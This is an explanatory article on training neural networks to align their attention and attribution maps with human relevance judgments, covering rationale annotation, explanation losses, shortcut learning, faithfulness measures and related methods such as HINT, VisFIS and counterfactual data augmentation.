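# Aligning neural network attention with the features people judge relevant

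## Attention, human relevance judgments and shortcuts

Attention alignment methods aim to make a neural network use the same parts of an input as people do. A human rationale is the set of words or image regions that a person marks as justifying the correct answer, such as the phrases that show a film review is favourable or the area of a photograph containing the animal named in its label. Engineers train the model with an explanation loss, which penalises differences between the model's weighting of the input and the rationale, or they shift the weighting while the model runs.

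The idea of training models on human relevance judgments is older than the neural networks that now use it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight evidence in film reviews to save labour. Any of the hundreds of words in a review could be responsible for its label, so a hint about which ones mattered should let an algorithm learn from fewer examples. Later researchers also hoped to make models more robust, since models often reach correct answers through accidental cues and fail where those cues are missing. A model that used the same evidence as people would be "right for the right reasons", which Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, connect with the promise of generalisation.

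### Attention weights

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or square patches of an image) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. Attention is the step in which these vectors exchange information. For example, a model might have to decide whether the sentence "The film was not good" is praise. To update the vector at "good", an attention head computes a query vector from it and a key vector from each of the five words. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, scales the results and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, called attention weights. The weights might be 0.05 for "The", 0.15 for "film", 0.05 for "was", 0.45 for "not" and 0.30 for "good". The head then multiplies each word's value vector, a third kind of vector,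 by that word's weight and adds up the products. With 0.45 on "not", the new vector at "good" takes much of its content from the negation, which the model needs for this task.

Every word has its own row of weights, so one head produces a table of five rows and five columns. BERT-base, a text model, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, so it produces 144 such tables per input. Making a single heat map means combining them, usually by averaging, which loses much of the detail. For example, if one head puts 0.80 on "not" and 0.05 on each other word, while another puts 0.80 on "film" and 0.05 on each other word, their average is 0.425 on each of these two words and 0.05 on each of the other three. Two heads that both had those averaged weights would give the same result, although they compute something different.

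Averaging attention over layers can also mislead, because after the first layer the vector at "good" already contains information from the other words. A large weight on that position in layer ten therefore need not mean that the word "good" mattered. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) give this mixing as a likely reason why attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. Attention rollout multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to trace weight back to the original words, but it still ignores the value vectors. If a head puts a weight of 0.45 on a word whose value vector is close to zero, the head passes on almost nothing from that word.

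### Attribution maps

Attention weights describe the flow of information between positions within one layer. An attribution method starts from an output, such as the score for "negative review", and estimates how much each input feature contributed to it. The resulting scores, one per word or pixel, make up an attribution map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), an overview, includes attention among the sources of such scores, though researchers dispute whether it belongs there.

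Input gradients require the least computation of the dedicated methods. The gradient is the derivative of the output score with respect to each input number, and a large value means that a tiny change to that number would change the score noticeably. Each word enters the model as a vector, so the method combines the derivatives for that vector into one number, for instance by taking their overall length. Gradients only measure the effect of small changes. If the model is already almost certain, its probability may barely respond to small changes anywhere in the input, even though removing a word would reverse the decision.

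Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, grids that record where each learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over the grid to get one importance weight per map. It then adds up the maps using these weights, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the picture. This produces a blurry heatmap of the regions that raised the score. If the picture contains several similar objects, the heatmap often highlights only one of them.

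Deletion-based scores come closest to the everyday meaning of "it depended on this". They measure how much the model's output changes when a feature is removed or masked. Deleting "not" from the example sentence leaves "The film was good", so the probability of "negative" should drop sharply, while deleting "The" should have little effect. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but a text with missing or masked words is unlike the training data, so the model may react to the gaps themselves. Also, when two words carry the same evidence, deleting only one of them changes little, so both look unimportant.

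Each of these maps is specific to one answer, so the scores for "positive" differ from the scores for "negative". Attention weights are the same whichever answer is being explained, and because they are never below zero, they cannot show whether a word counted for or against that answer.

### How people mark what is relevant

People usually record relevance judgments on text by highlighting it. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to mark the words and phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid a film, and added, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Most of their annotators took roughly twice as long to label and highlight as to label alone.

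Projects give annotators different instructions. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) note that some projects ask for words that justify a label and others for words that are essential, or merely useful, and that the wording affects what people mark. Jakobsen and colleagues used a strict test for common-sense questions, asking annotators to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in their answer. They also let annotators choose the answer themselves. Most projects supply the correct label and ask only for the reasons, although people are not very good at explaining choices that someone else made.

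For images, annotators draw boxes or masks. A box is a rectangle around an object, which is quick to draw but includes some background. A mask follows the object's outline pixel by pixel and takes longer. Both record where an object is, which is a rationale only when the object is the reason for the answer. Questions about images need a more flexible method because the relevant region changes with the question. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, therefore showed people a blurred picture with a question and had them rub with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed. People sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and the racket when asked which game was in progress.

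Eye-tracking doesn't require people to mark the relevant features. A camera follows a person's eyes during the task, and software extracts the fixations, the places where the gaze rests. *AiR* (2020) recorded 20 participants as they answered questions about images and combined their fixations into one map per question. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), participants read charts, counted objects and searched crowded scenes over 7,109 trials. They could zoom in around the point of gaze and leave markers on objects they had already counted. According to *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (2024), collecting gaze data in a laboratory costs at least as much as highlighting, but using an ordinary webcam is much cheaper.

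Gaze indicates relevance less directly than highlighting does, because viewers don't mark the regions they look at as evidence. Sarch and colleagues point out that a viewer may fixate on a region to identify the target, rule out a distractor, check an interim conclusion or return to something already seen. A model trained to weight every fixated region would learn to weight the distractors too.

### Why rationales differ and leave things out

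Some disagreement arises because annotators differ in thoroughness. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, the sparsest annotator marked about 5 passages per review and the most thorough about 11. The thorough annotator's highlights overlapped with 91 percent of the sparse one's passages, while the sparse annotator's overlapped with only 40 percent of the thorough one's. The two largely agreed about what counted as evidence but differed in how much of it they marked. In other cases, annotators disagreed about which label a passage supported. One took "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another partly highlighted the same passage in support of "negative".

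Even experts can disagree about which features are relevant. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) had two legal experts mark the decisive passages for each of 76 pairings of a human-rights case with a legal article, and their agreement was low. Jakobsen and colleagues found systematic differences between groups of annotators defined by age and ethnicity, so a set of rationales partly reflects who supplied it. Agreement is higher in other work. Across six text datasets, DeYoung and colleagues report values between 0.62 and 0.85 for Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When several people have marked the same text, the researcher must still choose how to merge their marks, for example by keeping everything that anyone marked (the union) or only what everyone marked (the intersection).

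Omissions matter more for alignment than disagreement does, because an explanation loss usually treats everything outside the rationale as irrelevant. A rationale can be sufficient (the marked part supports the answer) without being comprehensive (containing all the evidence). If "great" occurs three times in a review and the annotator highlights one occurrence, the rationale is valid, but the loss penalizes a model that soundly relies on another. Hurried annotators also leave out evidence, and Das and colleagues observe that payment per task rewards people for uncovering as little of the picture as possible.

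Some human rationales don't include enough evidence to support the answer. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the example of a claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The rationale includes the release date but omits the album's title, so it doesn't show which album the date refers to. Other answers depend on the absence of something, such as personal attacks in a comment, which leaves nothing to highlight.

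### Shortcuts and new data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task. Suppose nearly every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, and few of the other animals do. A network can then label most cows correctly by detecting grass. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because its only objective is to predict the labels, and green texture may be easier to learn than the shape of a cow.

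In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) describe classifiers that decide whether a sentence contains an argument. These models tend to learn the vocabulary of the training topics, such as the minimum wage, instead of the general structure of arguments.

Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut, because researchers usually test on a held-back part of the same dataset. This in-distribution data has the same source and correlations as the training data, so its cows also stand on grass. Out-of-distribution data comes from a different source or has different correlations. For the cows, this could be photographs from another country, or the old photographs with the backgrounds swapped. The argument dataset that Kamp and colleagues use has both kinds of split, one with the same topics in training and test and one with different topics.

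A model's accuracy can fall on new data even if it did not rely on a shortcut, because the new data may come from different cameras, contain unfamiliar words or include harder examples. Swapping image backgrounds isolates a suspected background cue far better, but it cannot reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution map is plausible if it agrees with human rationales, and faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use an invented system to show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. The system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking map indicates a correct answer, but the highlights have no connection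 with how the system reached its answers.

The cow classifier can fail in the same way. Its map might almost match the mask that an annotator drew around the cow, even though the model depends on the grass. If someone painted the cow out of the picture, the model would still answer "cow" with full confidence. If someone then restored the cow and replaced the grass with sand, the answer would change. A map over the grass would have looked wrong but would have shown an engineer what the model depends on.

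Comparing an attention map with human marks cannot establish that the map is faithful to the model, so researchers delete parts of the input and measure how the prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted answer on input x, and let r be the part of the input that the map ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without r), which should be large if the model needed r. Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r alone), which should be near zero if r was enough. Both scores share the weaknesses of deletion, and Sun advises treating them as specific diagnostic tests. If r is a human rationale instead, the scores measure how far the model depends on the evidence that people chose.

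### The chain that alignment assumes

The case for attention alignment runs through three steps, each of which is supposed to cause the next:

1. Training or steering moves the model's map towards the human rationale.
2. The model comes to rely on the rationale and less on shortcuts.
3. Accuracy on out-of-distribution data rises.

To test whether training has moved the map toward human rationales, one can measure their overlap on examples the model did not train on. When the rationales are highlighted words, one can count how many of the model's top-scoring words the annotator also marked, and how many of the annotator's words are not among them. The guided attribution, which is the map that the explanation loss acts on, is most likely to pass because training optimised it directly, so a map from a different method is a harder test.

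To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, researchers need to change the input. They can remove the features people judged relevant and keep the shortcut, then do the reverse, and check how the model's answer changes. An attention map that better matches human judgments can't replace this test. When a transformer processes a photo of a cow on grass, early layers can mix information about the grass into the vectors at the cow's position. A later layer that puts all its attention weight on the cow then receives information about the grass too.

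Testing for accuracy gains requires out-of-distribution data and a comparison with the same model trained without rationales. Even a model that now relies on the rationale may gain nothing, because the annotators left out useful evidence or because the objects themselves, such as cows, look different in the new pictures. Accuracy can also rise without any change in what the model relies on, since any additional penalty may reduce overfitting, wherever the marked regions lie. A random-annotation control checks for this by training a model in the same way on random, shuffled or irrelevant regions. If the control improves just as much, the gain did not come from the human judgments.

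## Training losses that pull attention towards human annotations

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a classification loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. To bring in human rationales, researchers add a second term and minimise the sum:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the second term. At λ = 0 the rationales have no effect, and at a very large λ the labels hardly matter. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, describe the explanation loss as a combination of a guided attribution and a scoring function that measures the attribution's distance from the human rationale. The attribution method has to be differentiable, because training uses the effect of a small change in each parameter on the map. It also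 has to be fast, since it runs at every training step. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, therefore used gradients, attention and a trained explainer, and left out slower methods that perturb the input.

These methods need rationales only for training examples, and not for all of them. The explanation loss is zero for an example without a rationale, so the model learns from the label alone.

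### Contrast examples and gradient penalties

The classifier that Zaidan and colleagues trained in 2007 was a support vector machine, which has no attention weights. It gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. To use the highlights, they made several copies of each training review and deleted one highlighted passage from each copy. A positive review then had to score higher than each of its copies by a margin μ:

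score(review) − score(review without the passage) ≥ μ

For negative reviews, the inequality is reversed. Training can violate the requirement but incurs a penalty, and a separate parameter sets its size, much as λ does in later methods. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, and it reached 91.7 percent when only half of the reviews had highlights. However, the test reviews came from the same collection, and Zaidan and colleagues did not run a control with random annotations.

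The left side of the inequality has the same form as comprehensiveness, but with a human rationale in place of the model's top-ranked words. The constraint therefore acts directly on how much the classifier depends on the passage. Most losses for neural networks instead act on an attribution map, so they change what the model relies on only to the extent that the map reflects that reliance.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, chose input gradients as the map. Their annotators mark what is irrelevant, and the loss penalises the model for being sensitive to it:

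L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over examples, k over classes and j over input features. The first term is the classification loss, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the predicted probability. The last term is a common penalty on large parameters θ. In the middle term, Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the gradient counts only at irrelevant features. If the gradient at one background pixel is 0.03, its square is 0.0009, and with λ₁ = 1,000, the value in most of their experiments, the pixel adds 0.9 to the loss. A two-class model that assigns both classes equal probability has a classification loss of about 0.69 per example, so training strongly pushes that gradient towards zero.

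A loss could also reward large gradients at relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a confident model should often have small gradients even there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They expected the penalty to work because they assumed that explanations faithfully describe the model's behaviour, so constraining the explanation would also constrain the behaviour. The penalty did restore accuracy in an experiment with a planted shortcut. But gradients describe only the response to small changes, so a near-zero gradient at the grass does not guarantee that the model would give the same answer if the grass were replaced with sand.

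In a 1992 precursor to the method, Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun penalised all input gradients without any annotation and found that this could improve generalisation. Setting every entry of A to 1 gives this kind of penalty, which researchers can use as a control to test what the annotations add.

### Supervising attention step by step

A gradient penalty takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate a quantity that is itself a derivative. Supervising attention weights takes less, because the model already computes them in its forward pass. Engineers still have to choose which weights to supervise and what to compare them with.

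BERT and similar classifiers place a special classification token at the start of every text and predict the label from that token's final vector. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most researchers supervise this token's row of attention weights. The row has one weight for each token of the text, so it has the same shape as a rationale.

There is less agreement about which heads and layers to supervise. Some studies supervise all of them, some a fraction of the heads in each layer, and some only the last layer. Herrewijnen and colleagues averaged the heads of the last layer, and found that using attention rollout or only three heads instead made no significant difference. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised a single head,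 the seventh in layer 8. They got much the same results from any other head and from any layer between 6 and 11. This makes the method convenient, but also suggests that a head can match the rationale without having a particular role in the classification.

The rationale then has to be converted into target weights, because annotators usually mark each token with a one or a zero, while attention weights are fractions that sum to one. The simplest conversion divides by the number of marked tokens, so that each of k marked tokens gets a target of 1/k and the rest get zero. Another applies the softmax function to the ones and zeros. If one token out of four is marked, it gets 0.475 and the others get 0.175 each.

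The choice between division and softmax matters more for long texts. The film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues used average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. At that length, division puts the whole target on the marked tokens, but the softmax puts only about 16 percent there, so a model that matched the softmax target would give about 84 percent of its attention to unmarked text. HateXplain, which introduces a dataset of social media posts with annotated hate speech, adds a temperature to the softmax, a setting that can make the target more concentrated.

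Eilertsen and colleagues compared attention directly with the annotators' ones and zeros, without first dividing these by the number of marked tokens. When annotators mark two or more tokens, the loss can't reach zero, because the marked tokens can't all have a weight of one. The loss is still lowest when attention is split equally among the marked tokens, as it is with division.

Attention targets can come from explanations that people write in their own words, as well as from highlights. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2022) used such explanations to train models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The loss encouraged attention to words that appeared in the explanation.

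### The loss functions

Suppose a text has four tokens, the model's attention is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the annotator marked only the second token, so the target is (0, 1, 0, 0). The table gives the values of five common losses for this attention pattern and for a better aligned one, (0.05, 0.80, 0.05, 0.10).

| Loss | Calculation | First pattern | Better aligned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | mean absolute difference from the target | 0.40 | 0.10 |
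| Squared error | mean squared difference from the target | 0.225 | 0.014 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | sum of target × ln(target ÷ attention) | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Order loss | squared shortfall of each marked token against the highest unmarked one | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attention mass | attention on unmarked tokens ÷ number of tokens | 0.20 | 0.05 |

For the first pattern, the differences from the target are 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.4, and the mean of their squares is 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225. Tokens with a target of zero add nothing to the KL divergence, so it is ln(1 ÷ 0.2) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The definitions also vary between papers. Joshi and colleagues divide the KL divergence by the number of tokens, which gives 0.40 instead of 1.61.

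The losses also differ in which errors they penalise most. KL divergence penalises overlooking a marked word more harshly than squared error does. If attention on the marked word fell to 0.01, the KL divergence would rise to 4.6, and it would grow without limit as the weight approached zero, whereas squared error cannot exceed 0.5 in this example. The attention mass loss constrains how marked words share the attention least. If the annotator marks both "not" and "good", a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an attention mass loss of zero, while absolute error, squared error and KL divergence still push it towards equal shares.

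Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, devised order loss for poor-quality rationales. A program, rather than people, marked each text by selecting every word that appeared in a list of strongly positive or negative words. In a favourable review sentence that opens "Painful to watch, but", this method marks "painful" and misses "but". Training the model to focus only on the marked words would then teach it to ignore good evidence.

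Order loss only requires each marked word to score higher than the highest-scoring unmarked word. In the example, the marked word scores 0.2 and the highest unmarked word scores 0.4, so the ratio is 0.5 and the loss is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The loss would be zero at (0.15, 0.40, 0.20, 0.25), even though 60 percent of the attention is on unmarked words. Huang and colleagues used a ratio because their gradient-based word scores varied by orders of magnitude, which would have made λ hard to set for a loss based on differences.

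A gate loss deals with marked words that do not help in a particular sentence. It switches the penalty off at random, with a probability equal to the marked words' share of the total score. If the marked words hold 80 percent of the score, the sentence receives the penalty only one time in five, so training doesn't keep raising the score of an unhelpful word once the useful ones stand out.

Herrewijnen and colleagues compared all five losses on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, and none consistently outperformed the others.

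### Setting λ

Suppose training could end at either of two models. Model A has a classification loss of 0.30 and the first attention pattern from the table. Model B has the better aligned pattern but a classification loss of 0.35. With absolute error and λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.34 for A and 0.36 for B, so training favours the more accurate model. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.70 and 0.45, so training favours the better aligned model.

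The same λ can also favour different models under different losses. At λ = 0.2, absolute error slightly favours B, with totals of 0.38 for A and 0.37 for B. Squared error favours A, with 0.345 for A and 0.353 for B. KL divergence strongly favours B, with 0.62 for A and 0.39 for B. Changing the loss while keeping λ fixed therefore also changes the strength of the supervision.

On real texts, the losses differ in scale by orders of magnitude. With hundreds of tokens, each attention weight is only a few thousandths, and squaring it makes it much smaller. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured the losses on film reviews with a BERT model they had not yet trained, and found averages of 0.084 for KL divergence, 0.00072 for absolute error and 0.0000008 for squared error. Several earlier studies had left λ at 1. With squared error on long reviews, that setting would give the rationales almost no influence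 on training, so a null result would provide little evidence about attention supervision.

To correct for this, Herrewijnen and colleagues also multiplied the explanation loss by the ratio of the initial classification loss to the initial explanation loss, so that the two terms start out equal at λ = 1. They searched for the best λ between 0.1 and 100, and it still depended heavily on the loss and the amount of data. For squared error on film reviews, the best λ was 0.10 with all 1,472 training reviews and 61.40 with 100.

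They chose the λ that gave the best classification score on held-out data from the same source. Ross and colleagues warn against this when the data contains a shortcut, because the held-out data contains it too and the search may settle on a λ that is too small. They recommend increasing λ until the two loss terms are about the same size. They found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a much larger λ their model did no better than random guessing.

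Increasing the penalty weight λ can change a model gradually. Ross and colleagues built small images that a network could classify correctly by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. As they raised the penalty on the corners, it used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of λ before it switched to the top-pixel rule.

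In some applications, supervision changes the attention map substantially but barely affects accuracy. Eilertsen and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 100 in their hate speech classifier. The score for overlap between attention and human rationales, which counts a post as a match if the overlap exceeds half, rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while classification performance stayed about the same. At λ = 10, their usual setting, removing the tokens with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for an ordinary BERT model without attention supervision. The supervised map was much closer to the human rationales, but by this measure it was no better at identifying the tokens the classifier relied on.

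Evidence retrieval, a current application, shows a clearer drawback. Many language models answer questions with the help of a retriever, a separate model that searches documents for relevant passages. In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to find the passage in a clinical trial report that supports an answer about a treatment, rather than one merely on the same topic. Their main loss trains the retriever to place the passage with the evidence closer to the query than a passage without it. They added a second term, the KL divergence between an expert's rationale and the classification token's attention in the last layer. They weighted the words in the rationale by part of speech, giving nouns and verbs a weight of 1, determiners such as "the" 0.2 and punctuation 0.

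| λ | Share of the evidence found in first place | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

As λ rose, the most attended words came closer to reproducing the retriever's score on their own, but the retriever got worse at ranking the right passage first. Comprehensiveness hardly changed. Vargas and colleagues used one random seed, so the small differences could be noise, but the drop in retrieval performance at λ = 0.05 appears in nearly every ranking measure they report.

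Ferreira and colleagues also tried a formulation that avoids choosing λ. They minimised the classification loss subject to a cap on the explanation loss, which they set close to the lowest value that training on the explanation loss alone could reach. This guarantees strong alignment if training succeeds, whereas training with a fixed λ can leave a poor match whenever that helps classification. Researchers can therefore use it to study how a model behaves when its map closely matches the rationales.

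### Losses for images

The penalty of Ross and colleagues applies directly to images. For a photo of a cow on grass, an annotator outlines the cow, the engineer sets A to 1 for every pixel outside the outline, and training reduces the gradients there. If the annotator draws a box instead, the penalty doesn't cover the grass in the corners of the box.

Single-pixel gradients are noisy, so other methods supervise coarser maps such as Grad-CAM. They shrink the human mask to the heatmap's resolution and penalise the difference between the two, for example by squared error. A margin-based loss is less strict, because it only requires scores inside the marked region to exceed those outside by a set amount. *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-Based Explanations* applies a loss of this type to models that take both images and text. The resulting model reached 86.49 percent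 on a benchmark for locating the part of a picture that a phrase describes, 5.38 points above the previous best. A better map is a direct success on that task because the answer is a location, but it would be only a first step for a model that has to name the sport being played.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, ranked regions instead of comparing maps point by point. Their method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), starts from a trained model that answers questions about pictures. An object detector has already divided each picture into regions, such as a player, a racket and a fence. HINT fine-tunes the model in four steps:

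1. It scores each region for human importance, using the maps that Das and colleagues collected by having people sharpen blurred pictures. If the average value of the human map is E₁ inside the region and E₂ outside, the score is E₁ ÷ (E₁ + E₂).
2. It scores each region for importance to the model, by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region.
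3. It finds every pair of regions that the two sets of scores put in opposite order.
4. It adds up the gaps between the model's scores for those pairs, and this sum is the explanation loss.

Suppose the human scores are 0.9 for the player, 0.7 for the racket and 0.2 for the fence, and the model's scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The model wrongly scores the racket above the player by 0.4 and the fence above the player by 0.2, so the loss is 0.6. The racket and the fence are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing to the loss.

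Selvaraju and colleagues compared rankings because human scores lie between 0 and 1 while gradients can be any size. They computed gradients for the correct answer, even when the model had predicted another, because it is unclear what the right evidence for a wrong answer would be. In their formula λ multiplies the classification loss, with a value of 10 for question answering, so a larger λ gives alignment less relative weight. The classification term also discourages the model from simply shrinking its gradients. Halving them all would halve the explanation loss without correcting the order of a single pair, but a model that barely responded to the picture would answer badly. Order loss doesn't have this problem, since halving every score leaves the ratios unchanged.

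Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately applied HINT's loss to gradients rather than attention. In the model they used, attention selects regions early on, and later layers combine the result with the question. Those layers can produce the answer "yellow" for any question about the colour of bananas without using the picture, even if attention is on the right fruit. The gradient of the answer passes through all the layers, so a loss on it can change every parameter involved. HINT used human maps for only about 6 percent of the training data, and Selvaraju and colleagues reported higher accuracy on a test set whose answer frequencies differed from those in the training set.

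### Correcting explanations round by round

All of these methods assume that someone has annotated the data before training starts. In explanatory interactive learning, which Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting developed, annotation and training alternate. A person sees the model's prediction and an attribution map. If the prediction is right but the map highlights grass in the background, the person marks the grass as irrelevant, and the model trains on that correction.

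One way to train on a correction is to change the entries of A for the marked pixels from 0 to 1 in the gradient penalty. Another is to add new training examples, such as copies of the picture with the same label and different backgrounds. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of interaction to deep networks in scientific work. Other methods, which *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) surveys, let people revise the concepts a model uses rather than individual pixels.

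People focus on annotating mistakes the model actually makes, which could considerably reduce the number of annotations needed. In the two-rule images of Ross and colleagues, annotating about 1,000 examples, or 5 percent of the data, changed the rule the network learned. When every training batch contained some annotated examples, 50 were enough. However, these were tiny artificial images with one known alternative rule, and a network can learn many more wrong rules from photographs.

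Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for when nobody can say beforehand which inputs are irrelevant. They train a model, find the inputs with the largest gradients, and train a second model with a penalty on those inputs. Repeating this several times produces a set of classifiers that reach similar accuracy using different inputs, and an expert picks the one with the most sensible reasons. Choosing among finished models may be easier than marking pixels, but the set may not contain a good one.

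In both versions, the person judges the model by its map, so they will see nothing to correct if the map looks plausible but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

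## Other ways to train on human relevance judgments

An explanation loss acts on a model's attribution map, but engineers can also use human judgments to train the model's answers directly. They can alter a training example based on which features people marked as relevant, then specify how the answer should change, if at all.

### Hiding parts of the input

If the marked region justifies the answer, a model should be able to answer from that region alone and should be unsure without it. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) turned both expectations into training objectives for models that answer questions about pictures. As in HINT, the model receives the picture as boxes from an object detector. To hide a box, *VisFIS* sets every number that describes it to −1.

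Let f(x) be the model's probabilities over all possible answers, y the correct answer, x₁ the picture with only the important boxes visible and x₂ the picture with only the unimportant ones visible. The two losses are:

sufficiency loss = cross-entropy( f(x₁), y )

uncertainty loss = KL( uniform distribution, f(x₂) )

The sufficiency loss is the ordinary classification loss, applied to a picture that shows only the evidence. The uncertainty loss is lowest when the model gives every answer the same probability. For example, it is large if the model is asked the colour of a banana and still answers "yellow" with 95 percent confidence when the banana is hidden. This target is stricter than it needs to be, because the question still makes clear that the answer is a colour, yet the loss is lowest only when "seven" is as probable as "green".

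Both objectives need an importance score for every box. For one of their three datasets, Ying and colleagues took these scores from the human maps of Das and colleagues. Programs had generated the questions in the other two, so the researchers could look up the relevant objects.

The full VisFIS method also has two losses on gradient maps. One rewards agreement with the importance scores, and the other pushes the gradients at unimportant boxes towards zero. The table shows each objective's percentage accuracy on computer-generated scenes. The out-of-distribution questions have a different mix of question types.

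| Training | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 36.8 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3 | 38.3 |
| Small gradients at unimportant boxes | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| Sufficiency, with randomly chosen boxes | 71.7 | 39.1 |
| Sufficiency, with the important boxes | 71.9 | 40.9 |
| Agreement between gradients and importance scores | 72.0 | 41.6 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 |

Hiding random boxes, which requires no annotation, accounts for more than half of the gain from the sufficiency objective. The agreement loss on the gradient map was the most effective single objective, so in this experiment changing the input was useful alongside an explanation loss but not a better replacement for it. With random importance scores, VisFIS did worse than training on labels alone. On the dataset with the human maps, VisFIS reached 31.2 percent out of distribution, compared with 29.3 percent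 for the best method without human annotations.

Each objective also had a side effect when used alone. After uncertainty training, the model's accuracy when given only the important boxes fell from 48.8 to 10.8 percent, probably because it had learned to give low-confidence answers whenever any boxes were hidden. Sufficiency training raised the model's average confidence without the important boxes from 55 to 81 percent. VisFIS largely avoided both problems, with 76.7 percent accuracy when given only the important boxes and 43.6 percent confidence without them.

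How a box is hidden may also matter. An earlier method combined a gradient penalty with a sufficiency objective that shuffled the features of unimportant boxes. In Ying and colleagues' comparison, this method lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from 28.8 to 18.0 percent on the dataset with human maps.

Scores on the altered pictures were a poor guide to out-of-distribution accuracy. Across many models, accuracy from the important boxes alone had a correlation of 0.33 with out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 0.86 for in-distribution accuracy. Adding the scores for altered pictures to in-distribution accuracy did not improve the prediction.

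### Rewriting examples to change the answer

Zaidan and colleagues made contrast examples by deleting highlighted passages. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to rewrite a film review so that the opposite label applied, keeping it coherent and making only necessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. A rewrite took about five minutes and earned the editor $0.65. When two people edited the same review, they often changed different places. On average, both had edited only about a quarter of the positions that either had edited.

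The model then trains on both the original and the rewritten reviews. In the originals, "horror" is more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so a classifier learns to use both words. These words don't express an opinion, so editors leave them alone. Each word therefore occurs about equally often with both labels in the combined data and stops predicting the label, without anyone having to identify the shortcut beforehand.

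A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews scored 80 percent on other originals but only 51 percent on rewritten reviews, which is close to guessing. BERT, which had already been trained on much more text, dropped only from 87.4 to 82.2 percent. Kaushik and colleagues also compared training on 3,400 reviews, half of them rewritten, with training on 3,400 originals. Including the rewritten reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 on Twitter posts and from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp reviews. It lowered accuracy from 90.2 to 88.5 percent on original film reviews.

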